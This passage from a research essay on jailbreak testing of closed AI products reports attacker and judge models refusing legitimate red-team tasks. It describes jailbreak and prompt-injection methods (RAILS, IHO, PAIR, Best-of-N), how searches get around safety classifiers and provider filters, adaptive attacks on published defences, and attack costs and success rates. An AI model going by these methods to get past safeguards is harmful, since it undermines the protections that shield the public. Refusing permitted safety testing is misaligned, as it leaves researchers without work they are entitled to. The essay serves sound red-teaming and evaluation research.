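The most informative solution is to report the two kinds of success separately, as Wang and colleagues' formula allows. A combined rate would hide whether a model answers forbidden questions or offers careless alternatives, and a developer would need to fix these problems differently.

### Known answers after the search

The jailbreak tax experiments suggest a way to use reference answers that avoids the main objections to them. The known answer is used only after the search, to check whether the target model's answer is correct, so it doesn't push the model towards any particular wording. *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration* (2026) tests its attack this way on sets of 300 maths problems, and reports separately how often the model answers and how often the answer is correct.

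A tester could use a judge to guide an attack, keep the prompting method that works best, and then run that method on questions that the model has learned to refuse but whose answers are known. The judge's scores measure whether the method gets past the refusal, and the known answers measure how much of its ability the model keeps. A method that gets past the refusal but produces mostly wrong answers is still evidence of a flaw in the safety training, but it is weaker evidence that an attacker could get competent help.

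Checking a response against a stored answer works best when the comparison is mechanical, such as matching a number or a multiple-choice letter. A language model judging a long response against a stored answer can still be misled. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, reference answers helped least on the examples built to mislead judges.

For real harmful requests, a set of correct answers would be dangerous to write and store. Nikolić and colleagues suggest using harmful tasks with results that testers can check reliably, such as cybersecurity tasks where a program either works or doesn't. They also ask developers to give researchers access to versions of their models without safety training. Researchers would use these versions only as a baseline, to measure how often a model gets the task right without training to refuse, whereas RL-JACK uses an unaligned model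 to supply the text that its attack imitates.

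## What this means for testing closed commercial models

A tester outside the company usually has an account, a budget and no inside knowledge of the product. The argument for using reference-free attacks in that position has three premises:

1. Closed services return little beyond text, so attacks that need gradients or token probabilities can't run on them.
2. A proxy model's answers are a poor target, because the strongest models can give harmful answers that no available proxy could write.
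3. A reference-free score needs only the request and the response, so it can test the whole product, including any filters around the model.

If all three hold, the tester should use a judge's score to guide the search. The first can largely be checked in the providers' documentation, but the other two are easier to dispute.

### What providers return

In July 2025, Google added token probabilities to the Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud platform (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Users then reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, that requests for these probabilities had suddenly started to fail. J_Kvt later asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug, and was told that Gemini 3 models no longer return token probabilities and that this is intended.

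OpenAI's support for token probabilities is less uniform. According to an error message quoted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, reasoning models don't support them. But in another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reports getting them from both models with reasoning switched off. A grey-box attack could therefore run on those models with reasoning off, though the result may not hold with reasoning on.

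Anthropic has closed a different route, called prefilling, in which customers write the first words of Claude's answer and the model continues. Anthropic encouraged this in 2025 in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, and a tester could use it to supply an affirmative opening without any search. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, prefilling now returns an error on its newest models. Anthropic also tells customers in the guide to omit the settings that control random sampling. This rules out attacks that vary those settings, like the one whose 89% success rate Chouldechova and colleagues critically examined.

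A provider can run any attack on its own model and can give others some of that access. This section's premise mostly holds for everyone else, and their options have narrowed since 2025.

### Are proxies really too weak?

Lin and colleagues' objections to proxy answers matter most when the target is much more capable than the proxy. A stronger proxy would help, but a model that could write the best harmful answers would itself be dangerous.

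However, proxies are improving. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes a test in which the security firm Dreadnode used Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.5 to write the attacks and judge the responses. A model that capable could supply much better reference answers than the Vicuna-7B used in RL-JACK.

A crude reference answer may also be enough if it leads to prompts that transfer. In *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026) use an affirmative opening as the target on open models, then send the resulting prompts to closed ones. Their attack, RAILS, changes random tokens in a suffix and keeps the version with the lowest loss. It needs token probabilities from the open models but no gradients, so it can search on several models at once even if they split text into tokens differently.

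When the search ends, RAILS takes 100 suffixes from its history, half with the lowest losses and half from randomly chosen steps. A judge checks which of them work on the open models, and the best 20 go to the closed model. The table compares RAILS with prompts transferred from GCG and TAP. The TAP prompts came from a search on GPT-4 Turbo.

| Target model | RAILS | GCG | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.9% | 53.5% | 60.0% |
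| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 51.2% | 12.5% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.0% | 19.5% | – |

The success rates for RAILS are consistent with a test of 41 requests, so its lead over GCG on GPT-4 Turbo amounts to about one request. All three target models are old. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* lists shutdown dates in September and October 2026 for the GPT versions in the table, so those tests are unlikely to be repeatable.

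RAILS also depends on a judge more than its objective suggests. On Llama 2, the search for an opening alone succeeded on 42% of requests, about the same as GCG. Using a judge to help pick out the suffixes that worked from the stored candidates raised the rate to between 77% and 80%, depending on the other components.

Because proxies are weak, testers therefore have good reason to use a judge's score when the target is far stronger than any model they can run. Transferred prompts are still worth trying, since testing each one a few times takes little time or money.

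### Testing the product with its filters on

A reference-free attack treats a filter as part of the target. If the filter blocks a request, the response is empty and the judge scores it zero. The search then moves away from prompts that trigger the filter, just as it does from prompts the model refuses, so the tester doesn't need to know that a filter exists.

The drawback is that testers can't tell from a zero success rate whether a filter blocked the prompts, the model's training made it refuse, or a filter blocked the responses. This matters because a model that would have answered every prompt is protected only while its filters work.

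How much a tester can learn about why a request was refused depends on the provider. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a response blocked by one of its safety classifiers carries a flag and usually a category, such as cyber or biological harm, that identifies the classifier. Anthropic uses the same flag when the model itself declines, so if the category is blank, the tester can't be sure whether a classifier or the model refused. Counting the labelled blocks separately is still better than treating every refusal alike.

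The same system can lead a tester to credit an answer to the wrong model. A customer can ask for blocked requests to go to another model, so Claude Opus 4.8 might answer a request that Claude Fable 5 declined. Anthropic includes the name of the model that answered, but a program that saves only the text would lose it. In a longer conversation, later turns may go straight to the replacement for about an hour without the requested model running. Testers studying one particular model should leave this option off.

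Testers should also score partial answers, because a classifier can stop a response after some of it has already reached the customer. Anthropic advises customers to discard the fragment, which makes sense for an ordinary application, but an attacker would keep it.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes classifiers for cyber and biological misuse that can block a request or pause the model mid-response for several seconds while they review the output.

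### IHO against GLM-5.3-Flash

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* provides the clearest published evidence for testing the whole product in this way. The researchers ran IHO, which trains an attacker from a judge's scores, against GLM-5.3-Flash, a low-cost commercial reasoning model. The provider, Z.ai, runs a content classifier alongside the model but does not disclose how it works. The researchers saw the classifier deny requests during the tests. They counted each denied request as an empty response and changed nothing else in the attack.

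Each attack had 128 tries per request, and a response had to score above 0.8 on StrongREJECT.

| Attack | Trained against | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak-R1 | Other models, as published | 22.5% |
| Inpainting | No target | 27.5% |
| IHO | GLM-5.3-Flash itself | 85.0% |
| IHO | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5% |

The rates correspond to 9, 11, 34 and 37 requests out of 40. The attacker trained on Qwen is the fairest comparison with Jailbreak-R1, because neither was trained on GLM. It succeeded on about four times as many requests as Jailbreak-R1.

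That attacker also did slightly better than the one trained on GLM itself. The difference of three requests could be chance, but the researchers suggest it arose because Qwen is easier to jailbreak, which gives the attacker useful scores from the start of training. This complicates the case for searching directly on the closed product. The judge's score was clearly useful, but the attacker could learn from it on an open model, without querying GLM until the final test.

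A human check of the flagged responses lowered the estimates, but IHO's success rate on GLM remained high. The researchers ran the model with its reasoning effort set to low, though, and more reasoning might have made it more resistant. They also couldn't switch the classifier off, so nobody outside Z.ai knows how many of the failed attempts it stopped or how GLM would have done without it.

### How fixed tests overstate a defence

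Many tests of defences only replay a fixed set of old jailbreaks or run a standard attack with a small budget. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when attackers adapt to each defence. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They chose 12 published defences and picked the most promising attack for each from four kinds: gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and attacks written by people. For the human attacks, they held an online contest with more than 500 participants.

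For most of the defences, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Nasr and colleagues checked the successes by hand to make sure the attacks weren't exploiting flaws in the scoring.

Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, use extra text to keep the model on the user's task. They defend against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page. A fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that adapted to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. The contestants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. RPO, a defence against jailbreaks, adds an optimised prompt. Against RPO, a reinforcement learning attack succeeded on 98% of HarmBench requests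 and a gradient attack succeeded on 96%.

These results support searching for new prompts against the target model instead of replaying old ones, but they don't show that the search must work without a reference answer. Some of the attacks had access to weights or token probabilities. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommend working directly on text, which is encouraging for testers who can only work with text.

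They also gave their attackers knowledge of how each defence worked and plenty of computing power, which outsiders lack, because the aim was to find out whether any reasonable effort could break a defence. A tester facing an undisclosed filter has to find its weak points by trial and error. Even the published defences looked strong until someone adapted to them, so a commercial product that survives a short outside test may not have faced a good enough attack.

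### Money, limits and moving targets

Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic. If each prompt has 100 tokens and each response has 1,000, including the model's reasoning, one query costs about 4 cents. The table applies that price to the numbers of queries in earlier experiments. The PAIR and Best-of-N figures are maximums.

| Test | Queries | Cost |
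|---|---|---|
| PAIR, 100 requests | 9,000 | $370 |
| IHO, training | 92,160 | $3,760 |
| IHO, 40 requests | 20,480 | $840 |
| Best-of-N, 159 requests | 1,590,000 | $64,900 |

The judge costs extra. Even so, most of these sums are within reach of a university group, and cheaper models reduce them further.

Blocked requests cost less because they produce little or no output. The *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record that on 24 September Anthropic resumed charging for some requests that its classifiers block before any output, including those in the biological category. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. With 100-token prompts, 92,160 blocked requests would add about $74, so the charge mainly affects attacks with very long prompts. Blocked requests also count towards the customer's rate limit, which may slow a large search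 more than the charge does.

Losing the account is a more serious obstacle. OpenAI suspended the IHO researchers' account during preliminary experiments, even though they had a research access grant for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). For similar reasons, they did not attack Anthropic's models and chose GLM-5.3-Flash instead. Decisions like this distort the published record, because the products with the most published jailbreaks may be the ones whose providers tolerate testing, and a lack of published jailbreaks for another product may reflect its provider's enforcement.

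Providers are also getting better at telling users apart. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced profiles that let resellers identify the customer behind each request, so that Anthropic can ban one customer instead of the whole reseller. OpenAI asks applications to send a similar identifier. A testing firm could use these identifiers so that a ban over one client's project doesn't stop its other work, but they also make it easier to single out a researcher who goes through a reseller.

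In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed that providers protect good-faith safety researchers from legal action and account suspension. Legal protection alone would not have helped the IHO team, whose experiments ended when it lost its account. The team's case also suggests that a grant of protection does little unless it reaches the people or programs that enforce the rules.

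Tests of closed models can also be hard to repeat, because the filters around a model may change while its version name stays the same. OpenAI says it is continuously changing the safeguards on GPT-5.6, and the Gemini users learned from an error message that token probabilities were no longer available. If a search takes several weeks, the last prompts may go to a different product than the first. A tester can check for this by sending the same small set of prompts at the beginning and end, several times each to allow for random variation.

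Customers may not all get the same product either. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same capabilities as Claude Fable 5.2, only to organisations it has verified. Testing Fable, the public model, therefore doesn't establish how Mythos behaves.

### When the tester's own tools refuse

Safety training can make the attacker model or the judge refuse to take part in a test. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda of Dreadnode told Help Net Security that the agent running the firm's tests sometimes refused because it interpreted the operator's aim as harmful. Dreadnode therefore chose Kimi 2.5 as both attacker and judge in its test of Meta's Llama Scout. One operator ran 674 attacks in about three hours, with a reported success rate of 85%.

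Using the same model to write the prompts and score the responses solves the refusal problem, but the model may overrate the kind of response its own prompts tend to produce. Help Net Security warns that some of the hundreds of findings from such tests may be scoring errors. The target was a mid-sized open model from April 2025, so the 85% figure is weak evidence about current commercial products.

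The testing tools are most likely to refuse on the gravest subjects. Dheekonda mentioned self-harm and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as areas where the strongest models decline to write attacks. If a judge refuses to evaluate a harmful answer and the program records a zero, a successful attack counts as a failure. A product could then look safest in the categories that were tested least reliably. Testers can avoid this by counting the tools' refusals by category and leaving those attempts out of the success rate.

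### What a success or a failure supports

If someone reads the model's response and confirms that the jailbreak worked, that proves the product had a weakness at that time and in that configuration, no matter how the tester found the prompt or how poor the judge was. Whether the response would really help someone cause harm is a separate question, as the jailbreak tax experiments showed.

A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. It shows only that this attack, with this judge and budget, found no jailbreak. Someone who tested GLM-5.3-Flash only with Jailbreak-R1 would have reported that the model withstood the attack on 31 of 40 requests, but IHO failed on at most six with the same number of tries.

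Some arithmetic helps to show how little a run of failures can rule out. If n independent tries at a request all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that each try had a success chance no higher than

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 512 tries, that is about 0.6%. If the true chance of success is one in 2,000 per try, all 512 tries would fail 77% of the time, and the product would appear to have resisted the attack. An attacker with 10,000 tries would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

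The bound also applies only to prompts from the same attack, and not to prompts the same attacker produces after more training. It assumes that the judge recognises every harmful response. If the judge misses half of them, the bound on the true success chance doubles.

A low success rate can still show that a product has improved since the previous version, if the tester uses the same attack, judge and budget for both and neither version was tuned to block that attack. It can also show that casual misuse is harder than it was. It can't show that the product is safe against someone willing to spend more or devise a new attack.

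### The case for deeper access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that queries alone can't support a thorough audit. Auditors who see only outputs can't study the parts of a system separately, and they learn little about why a failure happened or how to fix it. With access to the weights, they could run stronger attacks, examine the model's internal processing and fine-tune it to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see material such as information about the training data and the developer's test results.

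One reply is that black-box testers have the same access as most people who might misuse a commercial product, who also have an account and see only what it returns. If a tester with that access can get harmful answers, so can they, and inspecting the weights would not make the finding less valid. Nasr and colleagues point out that gradient attacks on language models are unreliable, which also weakens the claim that access to weights automatically gives stronger attacks.

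But neither reply answers the point about failures. An auditor certifying a product needs evidence that no attack would work, and a list of failed prompts is weak evidence. With fine-tuning and internal inspection, auditors can look for dangerous abilities that a search over prompts would miss. Casper and colleagues are therefore right about audits that end in a judgement of safety, though their argument applies less strongly to tests meant only to find weaknesses.

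Providers worry that deeper access could leak the model or its trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest ways to limit that risk, such as letting auditors run their tools remotely without copying the weights, or having them work on the company's premises under a legal agreement.

Testers could answer the question about layers with more limited access. Suppose a provider let them send the same 100 prompts with the filters on and off. If the model alone gave 60 harmful answers and the whole product gave 5, the filters would be stopping 55 harmful answers that the model's own training had not prevented. A provider could run that comparison for an outside tester without revealing the weights or how the filters work.

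### Contests and private tests in 2026

Some AI developers already combine public testing with deeper access for selected people. Gray Swan, a security company, helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their models before release. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company's public Arena offers only models with their safeguards in place. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for the leading developers. Some of these use models without safeguards, and the participants are vetted and sign nondisclosure agreements.

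The relaunched Arena opened on 20 October 2026 with a contest on prompt injection against AI agents. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes. Each agent works in a simulated environment, so one can check whether it carried out the hidden instruction. This is a more reliable test of success than a judge's opinion of a long harmful answer.

A contest also solves some of the problems that outside researchers face. The sponsors have agreed to the testing, and participants don't have to worry about losing their provider accounts over an ordinary attack. But the organiser chooses the tasks and the models, and the private results may never become public.

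These contests suggest that products have become harder to break. In Gray Swan's first Arena, in September 2024, skilled participants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day. Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, told Kahn that developers have since made their models substantially more robust. He also said that fewer people now have the skill and inclination to attack them, because testing agents takes more technical knowledge than testing chatbots did. A fall in successful attacks could therefore come from better defences or from fewer capable attackers.

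### What a test report should state

Readers can interpret a success rate only if they know how the tester obtained it. For a closed product, a report should give at least the following:

- **The product:** the exact model name, the platform, the dates of the first and last queries, the system prompt, the reasoning setting and any tools. It should also say whether another model could answer blocked requests.
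- **The access:** whether the attack used anything besides the returned text, such as refusal categories or token probabilities, and whether the provider had approved the test or relaxed any limits.
- **The requests:** how many there were, where they came from, and whether the attacker or judge had trained on any of them.
- **The budget:** the number of tries per request and the number of queries used in training, including those on other models. Success rates at several budgets are more useful than one at the maximum.
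- **A baseline:** the result of sending the plain request the same number of times.
- **The judge:** which model steered the search and which graded the result, with the threshold for success and the number of flagged responses that people read.
- **Blocked and partial responses:** how they were scored, with labelled filter blocks counted separately from other refusals.
- **Missing attempts:** how often the attacker or judge refused to take part, by category, and whether a ban or rate limit cut the test short.
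- **Disclosure:** whether the tester told the provider before publishing, and whether the confirmed jailbreaks still worked afterwards.

Disclosure belongs on the list because researchers don't always coordinate with developers before publishing. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that he had not contacted Meta before publishing harmful outputs from Llama Scout word for word, and that he hadn't checked whether later versions resisted the same attacks. The IHO researchers plan to release their code and trained attackers, but not a collection of working prompts and responses, which anyone could use without skill or computing power.
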